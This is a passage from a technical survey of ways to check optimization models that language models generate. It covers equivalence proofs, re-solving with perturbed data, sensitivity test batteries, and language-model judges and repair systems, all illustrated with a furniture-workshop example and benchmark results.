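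Zhang and colleagues give an example from MAMO's easy problems. The task is to choose among four tour packages at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. A small language model left both quality requirements out of its mathematics and its code, and left one capacity limit out of the mathematics only. ORSMT found and repaired that difference, so the mathematics and code matched. But without the quality requirements, the best plan in both was to buy nothing, at a cost of 0. The proof of equivalence could not catch this error because the mathematics and code shared it, but answer matching did, since the correct answer was 16,300.

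Such cases are common when the generator is weak. After ORSMT's repairs, the mathematics and code matched in 16,053 of the 18,204 outputs, but only 7,309 had the right answer, so in more than 8,700 outputs the mathematics and code matched but gave the wrong answer.

To find such omissions, someone must also formalize the problem text. Zhang and colleagues record each requirement as a formal condition linked to its source sentence. The logic solver then looks for a plan that the model allows but the condition rules out. The sentence about the workshop's paint becomes x + 3y ≤ 9, and the plan (0, 4) again exposes the omission. If ORSMT can't translate a sentence, it leaves that requirement undecided instead of treating it as met.

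In a test on 654 pairs of mathematics and code, this check certified 293 and found that 54 broke an explicit requirement. Another 75 failed only on conditions about symmetry, and 232 were left undecided. If the conditions come from a benchmark's reference formulation, a certificate shows only that the model satisfies that formulation. A language model can also propose the conditions from the text, but it might miss the same sentence that the generator missed.

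Checking the requirements one by one also can't reveal that a model is too strict. A workshop model with "exactly 4" units of labour satisfies every requirement in the text, since a plan that uses exactly 4 units also uses at most 4. To catch this error, the logic solver must look for a plan that meets every requirement but is forbidden by the model, such as 1 desk and no shelves. That search needs a complete list of the requirements, which amounts to a reference model.

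## Re-solving a model with changed data

The workshop will put new numbers into the same model next month, so the model needs to be right for those numbers too. Some researchers therefore judge a model by how its answer changes when the data change. Wang and colleagues argue that a model should be correct for every possible set of data, and that a correct answer on one set cannot establish this.

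A perturbed instance is the same problem with some of its numbers changed. If a grader has a reference model, it can solve both the reference and the model being graded on several perturbed instances and compare the optimal values. Without a reference, it can check whether the answer changes in a way that makes sense for the problem.

### New data with a reference model

All four wrong models of the workshop return 11 on the original data. The table shows each model's best profit as labour changes. In the last row, the generator has fixed labour at 5 units and subtracted a false setup cost of 2.

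| Model | 4 units (original) | 4.5 units | 5 units | 6 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paint constraint left out | 11 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Fractions allowed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| "Exactly" instead of "at most" for labour | 11 | Infeasible | 13 | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Labour fixed at 5, false setup cost | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With 6 units of labour, the correct model gives a profit of 13 from 3 desks and 2 shelves, which use up all the paint. The model without the paint constraint adds a third shelf and gives 15. The "exactly" model is infeasible at 6 and 8 units because the paint and the desk limit allow at most 5 pieces. Allowing fractions makes no difference at those levels, but with 4.5 units, the extra half unit goes to half a shelf, and the profit is 12 instead of 11.

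Whether re-solving exposes a wrong model depends on the new data. With 5 units of labour, three of the four wrong models still match. The model without the paint constraint gives the right value for any amount of labour below 6, so a grader who tried 3, 4 and 5 units would pass it each time.

Changing other numbers exposes other errors. If the program reads the desk limit from the place where the desk's profit is stored, raising that profit from 3 to 5 gives a total profit of 20 instead of the correct 17. Changing the profits can also reveal the missing paint constraint. If a desk earned 1 and a shelf 3, the correct model would give 9 and the faulty one 12, because the faulty model's solution would be to make 4 shelves.

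If two models use the same units but give different results on the same data, they aren't equivalent. Matching results prove much less, however many there are, because a constraint missing from one model may not affect the result until the next data set.

### Choosing the data

The easiest way to get new data is to draw them at random. In the ORGEval experiment by Wang and colleagues, random data made more than 60% of the models infeasible, and the share was similar across the four language models that had written them.

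The verdicts were inconsistent for 5.89% of the remaining pairs, meaning the optimal values agreed on some of the five data sets and differed on others. This share ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o to 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.

Wang and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a weakness of comparing values, but it is also a good reason to use more than one data set. Two equivalent models that use the same units have the same value on any data, so each inconsistent pair contained two different models. A grader that used one data set could have missed the difference, but one that used all five and rejected a model after any mismatch would have rejected a model in every such pair. The experiment doesn't show how many wrong models matched on all five sets.

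A grader can more easily avoid infeasible data by starting from the original numbers, which have a solution, and changing one or two at a time. Infeasibility can also be useful when it affects only one of the models, as with the "exactly" model at 6 units of labour.

Software testers have long faced the same problem. They call it coincidental correctness when a program runs a faulty line and still produces the right output. Zhang and colleagues cite a precedent from database research, *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, in which Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) tested whether an AI system had turned a question into the right database query. A wrong query can return the right result from one database, so they ran the system's query and a reference query on several. They chose databases on which slightly altered versions of the reference query gave different results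 from the original.

The same idea would work for optimization models. A grader could delete each constraint of the reference model in turn and look for data on which the deletion changes the optimal value. For the workshop's paint constraint, data with 6 units of labour would work. This method covers only errors that someone has thought to try, but it's more efficient than relying on random data to make the right constraint binding.

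### ReLoop: extreme changes without a reference

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference model. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, instead test whether each number in the problem has a noticeable effect on the answer. ReLoop is a system that writes optimization code, tests it and repairs it. Its test for missing constraints works as follows:

1. A language model reads the problem and lists up to ten constraints that the code should contain, with the type of each and the data it uses.
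2. ReLoop makes an extreme change to those data. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100 and anything else by 0.01.
3. The solver runs the changed model.
4. If the optimal value has moved by less than 5%, ReLoop flags the constraint as probably missing and asks the language model to repair the code. It records a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain and does nothing. A larger change, or an infeasible result, counts as evidence that the constraint is present.

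A similar test looks for missing terms in the objective by multiplying costs by 0.001 and revenues by 100.

In the workshop example, ReLoop would cut the stock of paint from 9 units to 0.009. The correct model then allows no desks or shelves, so the profit drops to 0 and the paint constraint passes the test. If the model lacks that constraint, the profit stays at 11 and ReLoop flags the model. A small cut wouldn't reveal a missing constraint, because the best plan needs only 6 of the 9 units.

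On 203 of MAMO's complex problems, these tests and the repairs that followed raised the share of matching answers from 75.4% to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 60.6% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With Claude, 11 wrong answers became right and 2 right ones became wrong. Repairing a wrong model whose answer already matched by coincidence doesn't raise this share, so the scores may understate how many models ReLoop improved.

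The tests helped less on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 retail planning problems that Lian and colleagues built with many interacting constraints. Claude's accuracy stayed at 31.1% under the strict tolerance. They found that most of the remaining errors were in models that were self-consistent but represented a different problem. Every number in such a model may affect the answer, but in the wrong way. ReLoop can't detect this because it tests only whether each number affects the answer.

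Two other features limit what ReLoop can fix. The same language model writes the code and lists the constraints, so it might miss the paint both times. ReLoop also discards any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. This reduces the damage from mistaken repairs, but it would block a correct one if the missing constraint had inflated the profit by, say, 10%.

Zhang and colleagues later ran ReLoop on pairs of written mathematics and code that ORSMT had already classified:

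| ORSMT's verdict | Pairs ReLoop flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code differ | 181 of 1,897 | 9.5% |
| Mathematics and code agree | 29 of 7,859 | 0.4% |

ReLoop's recall, the share of faulty cases it flags, is 9.5%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ReLoop, because it tests the code against the problem text and so can't detect a mistake in the written mathematics when the code is correct. The low recall still shows that ReLoop is a poor substitute for comparing the mathematics and the code directly.

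Other systems vary the method. *OptiLoop* (2026) tests how generated models respond to price changes when several models have to coordinate, and it repairs those that fail. *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to turn a model into simpler questions, for instance by altering a constraint, and has a language model judge the results.

### False alarms from slack limits

Even an extreme change to the data may leave a correct model's result the same. Suppose the workshop can store 10,000 finished pieces. ReLoop would cut this limit to 10, but the workshop makes only 4 pieces, so the profit would stay at 11. ReLoop would then flag the storage limit as missing, although the model contains it.

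Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that must decide which of three depots to open. The cheapest plan leaves one depot closed, so cutting that depot's capacity changes nothing. When they applied ReLoop's 5% rule to a correct model, the rule raised four warnings. A small cost could also trigger a false warning, because almost eliminating a delivery charge that makes up 3% of the total may change the total by less than 5%.

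Such cases are common. The 5% rule flagged 54.9% of the 326 correct models that Li and Hai took from the NL4OPT annotations. They also prove that a different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. With any threshold above zero, the rule flags some correct models because the limit remains slack after the extreme change, and with a threshold of zero it flags nothing.

These false alarms are harmful if someone discards the flagged models. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, write eight optimization models for each of 644 easy MAMO problems. A majority vote on the optimal value was right for 43.6% of the problems, but for only 29.8% when they first removed the models the rule flagged. ReLoop doesn't discard models this way, so the result applies to the rule rather than the complete system.

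### The role of each number

Li and Hai replace the threshold with a battery of tests that every correct model must pass. The tests depend on each number's role in the problem, which the text usually makes clear. For example, "at most" indicates a capacity, and "$10 per trip" indicates a cost. The table shows how the best value must change when a number rises.

| Role | Example in the workshop | Response when the number rises |
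|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 units of paint in stock | The best profit cannot fall |
| Requirement | An order for at least 1 shelf | The best profit cannot rise |
| Rate | 3 units of paint per shelf | The best profit cannot rise |
| Reward | A profit of 2 per shelf | The best profit cannot fall |
| Cost | A charge of 1 per delivery, in a problem about minimizing cost | The lowest cost cannot fall |
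| Ratio | At least 40% of pieces must be desks | The best profit cannot rise |

To run the tests, a program must be able to find where each number belongs in the model. ReLoop sometimes has to search the code for a variable with a similar name. In Li and Hai's system, a language model first lists the numbers in the text with their roles. The generator then writes the mathematical model with labels in place of the numbers, and the program fills in the values. Changing the stock of paint therefore changes that value everywhere the model uses it.

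#### Direction

The proofs that a correct model must respond in these ways are short:

- If the stock of paint rises, the model becomes looser, so the best profit can't fall.
- If each shelf needs more paint, any plan that is feasible now was also feasible before, because the number of shelves can't be negative. The best profit can't rise.
- If the profit on a shelf rises, every plan earns at least as much as before. So does the best plan.

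None of these arguments requires fractions, so the tests are valid for whole-number models too.

The bakery problem is an example of a failure. Li and Hai swapped one depot's capacity of 190 crates with a store's requirement of 110. In the resulting model, raising the supposed capacity made the problem infeasible and raising the supposed requirement made the plan cheaper, neither of which can happen in a correct model.

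But a direction test can't show that a number has any effect. In the workshop's model without the paint constraint, the profit stays at 11 however much paint there is. The profit never falls as the stock rises, so the faulty model passes the test.

#### Curvature

Extra labour is most valuable when labour is scarce. In a linear program, each additional unit can add no more profit than the one before it. If v(b) is the best profit with b units of labour, then for any step d,

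v(b) ≥ ½ [v(b − d) + v(b + d)].

To see why, take the best plan with b − d units and the best plan with b + d units, and average them. The averaged plan needs at most b units and earns the average of the two profits. The best plan with b units must earn at least that much.

An average of two whole-number plans may contain fractions, so the argument fails when the workshop can sell only whole pieces. The profit is 11 with 4 units of labour and 13 with 5, but it is still 11 with 4.5, below the average of 12. Li and Hai therefore run this test on a version of the model that allows fractions. In that version, the workshop earns 12 with 4.5 units, and the model passes the test.

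### Extreme limits

The battery also makes extreme changes, but it checks for an exact result instead of a large one. Suppose a shelf now needs a million units of paint. The workshop has only 9, so it can't make any shelves, and the best profit must equal that of a model that forbids shelves.

| Model | Original data | A shelf needs a million units of paint | Shelves forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
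| Correct | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Paint constraint left out | 11 | 11 | 9 |

In the correct model, the profit falls to 9, which comes from making 3 desks. The faulty model omits the paint needed for a shelf, so its profit stays at 11. But the same model gives 9 when the tester forbids shelves, and the difference between 11 and 9 shows that something is wrong. The tester can see this without knowing that the right answer to the original problem is 11.

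If the workshop makes only whole pieces, any paint requirement above 9 per shelf is enough to rule out shelves. If fractions were allowed, it could still make a tiny part of a shelf, but in a linear program that part disappears once the requirement is large enough. How large isn't known in advance, so the test tries two very large numbers and checks whether they give the same result. This can fail when the problem's data are extreme. Li and Hai built correct models in which one cost was ten billion times another, and the test wrongly rejected them until they used larger numbers.

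In a cost problem, making an activity extremely expensive should have the same effect as forbidding it. If the generator left that cost out of the model, the activity remains in the plan and the test can catch the error.

Setting a product's profit to zero is a less reliable test. If each shelf had to be sold with a desk, the workshop would still make desks that earn nothing, because it needs them to sell shelves. A correct model would then give a higher total profit than one that forbids desks, so Li and Hai don't require the two profits to be equal.

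#### Setting limits to zero

A related test sets a capacity to zero. If the workshop has no paint, the problem is still feasible because the workshop can make nothing. But if the workshop has promised a customer one shelf, the problem is infeasible without paint. A model that still returns a plan is missing the paint constraint or using it wrongly.

Li and Hai run this test only when they know that the result should be infeasible. They establish this by making the same change to a declared structure (a separate statement of the problem's constraints and objective) and solving it. A storage limit on a closed depot wouldn't cause a false alarm, because the declared structure would also remain feasible and the test wouldn't run.

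Another test is to set every requirement in a cost problem to zero. If doing nothing is then feasible and costs nothing, the lowest cost must be zero. A model that wrongly includes a setup cost even when nothing happens would fail this test.

### Swapping two products

If two products play the same part in a problem, swapping all their numbers only swaps their names, so the best value must stay the same.

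This test doesn't apply to the original workshop because only desks have a sales limit. Without that limit, the best plan would be 4 desks, for a profit of 12. Swapping the two products' profits, labour and paint would change the best plan to 4 shelves, again for a profit of 12.

Now suppose the generator gets the unit of paint wrong for shelves and multiplies the amount by ten, so its model requires 30 units per shelf instead of 3. The best plan still contains only desks, so the profit is 12 and the model passes answer matching. After the exchange, a shelf should need 1 unit of paint, but the model requires 10. That rules out shelves, so the model's best plan is 3 desks, and the fall in profit from 12 to 6 reveals the error.

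Tests that change one number at a time don't detect this error, because the faulty model behaves as a correct one would if the numbers were ten times as large. Increasing the amount of paint needed for a shelf still can't raise the profit, and making that amount enormous still has the same effect as forbidding shelves.

Li and Hai add simpler tests that don't depend on the roles of the numbers. For example, tripling the objective must triple the best value, and deleting a constraint can't make the best value worse. These rules hold for every mixed-integer program, including one written for the wrong problem. The tests can therefore reveal that the code reported the wrong value or misread the solver's output, but not that the model lacks a paint constraint.

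### Detection rates

To measure how many errors the battery catches, Li and Hai made 6,947 mutants, each a correct model with one known error introduced. The table gives the battery's detection rate for several kinds of error, along with its results for the 326 correct models.

| Error | Battery with a declared structure | Battery without one | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize and minimize switched | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
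| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Objective term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| None: correct model | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The battery flagged none of the correct models. The proofs guarantee this when the roles are right, so the result is mainly evidence that the software works as intended. The battery caught 56.1% of what Li and Hai call core errors, the first five in the table, and 40.4% of the 1,321 mutants whose answers matched by coincidence.

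The 5% rule flagged more mutants of most kinds, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct models. It flagged 56.4% of the models in which maximize and minimize were swapped, so a warning is weak evidence of that error. A warning is stronger evidence of missing constraints, because the rule flagged 86.8% of the models with that error.

The battery's main results relied on declared structures taken from NL4OPT's annotations, which is more information than the name "reference-free" might suggest. These annotations are complete formulations, and anyone who has one can also solve it on new data and compare the values directly, as in the example with 6 units of labour. The battery identifies exactly which response was impossible, but its detection rates with a declared structure don't show what it would catch without a reference.

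Without the declared structure, the share of all mutants flagged fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. The false-alarm rate stayed at zero in this experiment because Li and Hai took the roles from formal models. In normal use, a language model has to identify the roles from the text, and its mistakes can make the battery flag a correct model. For example, the language model might label the paint needed per shelf as a capacity, and the battery would then test the model on the false premise that needing more paint per shelf helps.

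Li and Hai reduce such alarms by skipping a test if the model uses a number in a place that conflicts with its supposed role. On models that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for NL4OPT, this cut flags on matching answers from 155 to 13. It also cut the share of wrong answers that the battery caught from 27.6% to 15.9%, because a conflict sometimes means that the generator has misused the number.

### Errors the tests cannot detect

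A constraint that never binds on the tested data has no effect on any test. Suppose a generator adds a false rule that the workshop can make at most 50 pieces. The rule changes nothing unless a test gives the workshop enough labour, paint and customers to make more than 50. Li and Hai prove that without such data, no test based on the solver's results can distinguish the model with the rule from the model without it. This matches the 0% detection rate for redundant constraints. More varied data would reduce the problem, but some data will always remain untested.

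Consistent unit errors are also hard to detect. The battery caught 38.8% of the mutants in which one number was ten times too large, nearly always by swapping two products. If a product has no interchangeable partner, usually no test can catch the error. Doubling the whole objective was never detectable, but that mistake doesn't affect the plan.

Missing constraints are the battery's most important gap in detecting coincidental matches. Without a declared structure, the battery caught none of the 846 mutants that lacked a constraint, because it then derives the expected results from the model's own structure. A model with no paint constraint provides no basis for expecting paint to matter. The test with a million units of paint works only if the tester has a separate record that shelves use paint and that paint is limited.

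Another safeguard in Li and Hai's system could help. Before running the solver, the system rejects a model that leaves out numbers from the list the language model took from the text. A model without the paint constraint would leave out the 9 for the units in stock, so this check should catch it if the language model listed that number.

The safeguard doesn't work for a requirement that has no number of its own. In the bakery problem, a depot can ship bread only if it is open. When Li and Hai deleted this requirement for one depot, the model allowed shipments from it without counting the cost of opening it, and the lowest total cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150. The battery of tests did not detect the error, though comparing the result with a reference value would have revealed it immediately.

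## Review by experts and by language models

The main argument for review is that a reader can find errors that tests miss. Li and Hai's tests did not detect that the faulty bakery model lacked the rule about open depots, but someone who compared the model with the problem text could see it. Only the text records what the client wanted, so someone has to check the model against it.

### What a reviewer checks

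Reviewers have to compare the problem text with the model in both directions. Wu and colleagues, who built the repair system OPT-Kraken, check from the text to the model to find requirements that the generator left out, and from the model back to the text to find things it invented. They also compare the mathematics with the code, and the problem's data with the numbers in both.

For the workshop, a reviewer would work through the following steps:

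1. **Variables.** Each variable should stand for something the workshop can choose. The workshop sells only whole pieces, so x and y must be whole numbers.
2. **Objective.** The workshop wants to maximize profit, with 3 for a desk and 2 for a shelf. Nothing in the text supports a setup cost.
3. **From each sentence to the model.** The sentence about paint should lead to x + 3y ≤ 9, with the right numbers and the inequality the right way round.
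4. **From each constraint to the text.** A constraint with no matching sentence must follow from the others or from common sense. Otherwise the generator made it up.
5. **Code.** The program should contain every constraint and read each number from the right place.

These steps would expose all four wrong versions of the workshop's model that return 11, as well as a program that reads the desk limit from where the desk's profit is stored.

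### How researchers organized expert review

The largest set of expert labels comes from Li and colleagues, who built OptArgus. Experts in operations research first validated 484 reference models and their code. Thirteen language models then wrote mathematical models for the same problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 outputs by whether they were faulty and, if so, how. Some of the faulty outputs had answers that matched the reference answers.

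Wu and colleagues did more to keep reviewers' expectations from influencing their judgments. They selected 339 outputs with wrong answers and had researchers with operations research expertise read each one before and after OPT-Kraken's repairs. The versions were anonymous and in random order, so reviewers didn't know which they were reading, and they didn't use the reference answer. They labelled each version faithful, unfaithful or indeterminate, and settled borderline cases by adjudication. The protocol description doesn't give the number of reviewers, how often they agreed or how long they took.

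Fifteen of the 339 cases were hard enough to need a separate explanation. The reviewers judged the model faithful in two of them, unfaithful in four and indeterminate in nine. In one of the unfaithful cases, the text required a total of 500, but the generator wrote "at least 500". The exact requirement made the problem infeasible, but the reviewers held that this didn't justify relaxing it. One of the two faithful models was a correct formulation of a problem that had no solution.

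No reviewer could settle the indeterminate cases by reading the problems more carefully, and someone would have to ask the client. Two NLP4LP problems specify a linear program, which allows fractions, but the quantities are numbers of people or pills. A BWOR problem about ships doesn't make clear whether a spare ship first held at the end of the planning period costs a full year's maintenance and storage.

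Li and Hai used a faster protocol to review 155 models that had matching answers but failed their tests. A language model read every case first. People then checked every case in which it found a true violation or had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. But if the language model confidently overlooks a fault, a person sees the case only if it falls in the sample.

### Language models as judges

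A language model can also do the whole review. Li and Hai tested several language models on 60 correct mathematical models and 132 mutants, 12 for each of 11 kinds of error. Each language model received the problem and the mathematical model and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
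| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| Li and Hai's battery of tests | 47.7% | 0% |

The first two judges are about the same size, but Qwen labels most of the mathematical models wrong, including more than half of the correct ones, while the distilled DeepSeek model accepts nearly all the correct models and more than half of the mutants. DeepSeek-V4-flash, a much stronger language model, does better than Qwen on both measures. Taking a majority vote of five answers cut its false alarms from 12 to 7 of the 60 correct models. Letting it reason for longer didn't help, because recall was no higher than with the vote and the false-alarm rate was 30.0%.

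The recall figures slightly understate the judges' ability, because 24 of the mutants had a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, and neither changes the best plan. A single answer from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 97.2% of the rest.

More than two thirds of the models in this test were wrong, so a judge's flags were right more often than they would be with a generator that made fewer errors. If only 10 of 100 models were wrong, then at the rates in the table Qwen would flag about 9 of them along with 48 correct models, and only about one flag in six would be right. About half of the flags from the vote of five would be right.

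#### Demanding whole numbers

In most cases where the judge wrongly rejected a model, it objected that the model allowed fractional values, though the reference formulation allowed them too. It was as confident in these verdicts as in its correct ones.

Some of these accusations may be fair. The references came from NL4OPT's annotations, which treat every problem as a linear program, even when it involves things that come only in whole units. Even if the workshop's text didn't mention whole pieces, a judge could reasonably object to a plan for 2.5 desks. The false-alarm rates therefore include some disagreement about what the text means.

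Faulting a model for allowing fractions is clearly wrong in problems about blending fuel or planning a diet, where fractions make sense. Li and colleagues tell OptArgus's variable reviewer to demand whole numbers only when the problem text gives strong evidence that the units are indivisible.

#### Judging real output

Li and Hai also had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge 5,769 mathematical models that Qwen2.5-7B had written. It flagged 96.5% of those with wrong answers, and 84.0% of the models it flagged had wrong answers. But it also flagged 35.6% of the models with matching answers. Some of these may have matched by coincidence, so it is uncertain how many were false alarms.

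Even so, the judge helped choose among several attempts at the same problem. Its choices were right for 43.9% of NL4OPT problems, compared with 39.3% for a majority vote on the optimal value.

#### One overall verdict or a check of each line

The result of a review depends on the instructions as well as on which language model acts as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of review on 1,452 mathematical models, giving the judge the problem, the mathematical model and its best plan each time. In the first, the judge gave one overall verdict. In the second, it had to quote the sentence behind each constraint, compare every number, and list any requirement that no constraint covered.

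| | Overall review | Line-by-line review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among 576 models with wrong answers | 11 | 410 |
| Flagged among 876 models with right answers | 9 | 373 |

The overall review accepted almost every model. The line-by-line review caught 71% of the models with wrong answers but also flagged 43% of those with right answers. Zhang and colleagues rechecked the revisions based on its findings and adopted 231 of them, which raised the number of right answers among these models from 134 to 174.

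### OptArgus: a reviewer for each kind of error

Li and colleagues sorted modelling errors into four families with 83 specific types. In their system, OptArgus, each family has its own reviewer, a language model with instructions for those errors.

| Family | Types | What the specialist checks | Example in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | Direction, terms and coefficients | A false setup cost |
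| Variable | 18 | What each variable means, and whether it must be whole | Fractions of a desk allowed |
| Constraint | 31 | Missing, weakened or reversed requirements | No paint constraint |
| Implementation | 16 | Whether the code matches the mathematics | Paint constraint in the mathematics but not in the code |

The review proceeds as follows:

1. A coordinating language model reads the problem, the mathematics and the code, and chooses which specialists to call.
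2. Each specialist lists suspected faults, with the part of the model affected, the type of error, the evidence and a score for how well the evidence supports it.
3. If a suspicion depends on another specialist's area, the coordinator asks for a second opinion.
4. Fixed rules remove duplicates and warnings that merely follow from a more basic fault, then rank the rest.
5. If no suspicion survives, OptArgus reports nothing.

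The last step, the abstention rule, matters because a reviewer that always finds something to criticize is of little use on correct models.

Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single reviewer that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same list of errors. Like OptArgus, the single reviewer could report no errors, but it did the whole review in one call. On the 484 correct cases, OptArgus wrongly reported errors 14.7% of the time and the single reviewer 51.7%.

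In another test, experts put one known error into each of 1,266 cases. OptArgus's first finding gave the right error family in 76.7% of them and the exact type in 40.3%, compared with 72.3% and 33.9% for the single reviewer. The specialists improved the diagnosis only modestly, and most of their benefit came from raising fewer false alarms.

On the 6,292 real outputs, OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617 and the single reviewer 0.521. F1 combines recall with precision, which here means the share of flagged models that are actually wrong:

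F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong models and also flags 40 correct ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. But very different reviewers can have the same score. A reviewer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.47 has an F1 of about 0.617, and so does one with 0.617 for both.

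A reviewer that flagged all 6,292 outputs would have an F1 between 0.30 and 0.56, because between 1,126 and 2,464 of them were faulty. The lower count is the number of outputs with a variable error, and the upper count is the sum for all four error families. OptArgus scored above this range, but the single reviewer may not have done better than flagging everything. OptArgus was best at recognizing constraint errors, with an F1 of 0.579, and worst at implementation errors, with 0.431. Finding implementation errors involves comparing the mathematics with the code, which a logic solver such as ORSMT can often do with proof.

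### Opt-Verifier: translating the model back into words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, check a model by having language models turn it back into ordinary language. The system makes two checks:

- **Structure.** Before any modelling, a language model reads the text and writes down the type of problem, the variant and the specific requirements. Once the generator has written its model, another language model describes that model in the same form without seeing the text. A third compares the two descriptions and comments on any differences.
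- **Solution.** The solver finds the best plan, a language model explains in words what the plan would mean in practice, and another looks for anything illogical or impossible.

The generator then revises the model using the comments.

If the workshop's model lacked the paint constraint, its description would include labour and the desk limit but not paint, and the first check should catch the difference. The second check would find no problem, because making 3 desks and 1 shelf really is possible.

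The structure check can also find requirements that are missing from the problem description. Liu and colleagues give the example of a maximum-flow problem, where the goal is to find how much water can pass through a network of reservoirs. Whatever enters an intermediate reservoir must also leave it, but this rule isn't in the description, and GPT-4o-mini left it out. The model could still identify the problem as one of maximum flow, and it included the rule when asked for the standard model of that problem. Checks that work through the text sentence by sentence could miss this omission.

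With GPT-4o-mini as the language model throughout, the full system got the right answer to 45% of IndustryOR's problems, compared with 24% for a simple prompt. Removing the structure check lowered the score to 29%, and removing the solution check lowered it to 41%.

#### False alarms

Liu and colleagues tested the reviewers themselves on 30 correct models and 270 corrupted ones, split evenly over three levels of difficulty. They report high precision and recall for the corrupted models, with a precision of 83% for the structure check on hard problems. That precision is inconsistent with high recall, because each level had only 10 correct models and therefore at most 10 false alarms. At 83% precision, the check could have caught at most about 50 of the 90 corrupted models. The figure would make more sense as the share of accepted models that were correct. The test was also easier than normal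 use, because the structure check compared models with a description people had prepared, not one a language model had extracted from the text.

Zhang and colleagues found many more false alarms when they ran Opt-Verifier on outputs whose mathematics and code ORSMT had already compared. The structure check flagged 86.9% of the outputs where the mathematics and code differed, but also 58.2% of the 7,867 where they agreed.

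The 58.2% is not quite a false-alarm rate, because some of the flags may be correct. Opt-Verifier compares the model with the text, and mathematics and code that agree can both be wrong. Of the 7,867 outputs, 4,588 had the right answer. Even if the structure check flagged all 3,279 of the others, its remaining 1,297 flags fell on outputs with the right answer, so it flagged at least 28% of those. The solution check flagged 7,001 outputs, so by the same reasoning it flagged at least 81% of those with the right answer.

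One of the solution check's mistakes was in simple arithmetic. For a BWOR problem with a lowest cost of 34, it rejected the correct plan in favour of an alternative whose listed costs add up to 37.

### Acting on a review

A false alarm does no harm if someone reads and dismisses it, but a language model that rewrites the mathematical model in response can make a correct model wrong. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Opt-Verifier's reviews and revisions raised the number of right answers from 4,931 to 7,070 out of about 18,200, but 511 of the original 4,931 were no longer right afterwards.

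Wu and colleagues measured rescue, the share of wrong outputs that a repair makes right, and regression, the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash review and repair 801 of its own outputs in several ways. Before repair, 44.8% of the outputs had the right answer.

| Method | Rescue | Regression | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to check and repair | 21.3% | 0.3% | 56.4% |
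| More detailed generic review, first version | 25.6% | 2.8% | 57.7% |
| More detailed generic review, second version | 26.7% | 8.4% | 55.8% |
| OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% | 64.9% |

The more detailed reviews fixed more wrong outputs than the single prompt but also damaged more correct ones. One of these reviews ended with fewer right answers than the single prompt. OPT-Kraken fixed the most wrong outputs and damaged only 2 of the 359 correct ones.

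OPT-Kraken failed to clear 21.7% of the correct outputs, but a suspicion alone doesn't permit a change. The system first extracts the requirements from the text, without looking at the model, and must quote the source sentence for each. Any finding must cite this evidence. For a local repair, the system then lists which parts of the model may change and which must stay the same. If the generator had written the paint constraint with "at least", the repair could reverse the inequality but couldn't change the profits or the labour constraint. A separate review compares the repaired version with the text, and the system keeps the original if the repair fails this review.

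The link to the text seems to be the most important part. When Wu and colleagues replaced the extracted requirements, data and two-way checks with an ordinary search for errors, the rescue rate fell from 36.9% to 12.4% and the regression rate rose from 0.6% to 3.3%.

Rescue and regression depend on the final answer, so they miss any damage that leaves the answer unchanged. The blind expert review partly fills this gap. Of the 339 outputs with wrong answers, the reviewers could judge 330. They found 9 faithful before the repairs and 171 afterwards. The repairs fixed 163 unfaithful models and spoiled one faithful model. The review did not cover outputs that started with the right answer, which is where hidden damage would matter most.

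### Shared misreadings

Li and Hai object that a language model acting as judge has its own blind spots, and that self-criticism is least reliable when the generator is unreliable. If the generator misread the sentence about paint, a judge trained on similar data might misread it in the same way and approve the resulting mathematical model.

Their tests of judges don't measure this risk. They made the mutants by changing correct models, so the errors didn't come from a language model's misreading. For the real outputs, Qwen wrote the models and DeepSeek judged them. A judge with high recall in these tests can recognize errors, but it might still miss its own.

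The repair experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer, because each language model reviewed its own output. When GPT-5.6 Sol was simply asked to check and repair its work, it fixed 7.9% of its wrong outputs and spoiled 6.6% of the right ones, so its score rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. OPT-Kraken, using the same language model, fixed 29.9% of the wrong outputs and spoiled none of the right ones. So GPT-5.6 Sol could correct many mistakes that it missed in a simple review, once it had to tie each finding to the text. The other 70% remained wrong, but this doesn't show how many were misreadings. The system may have suspected some faults that it couldn't repair.

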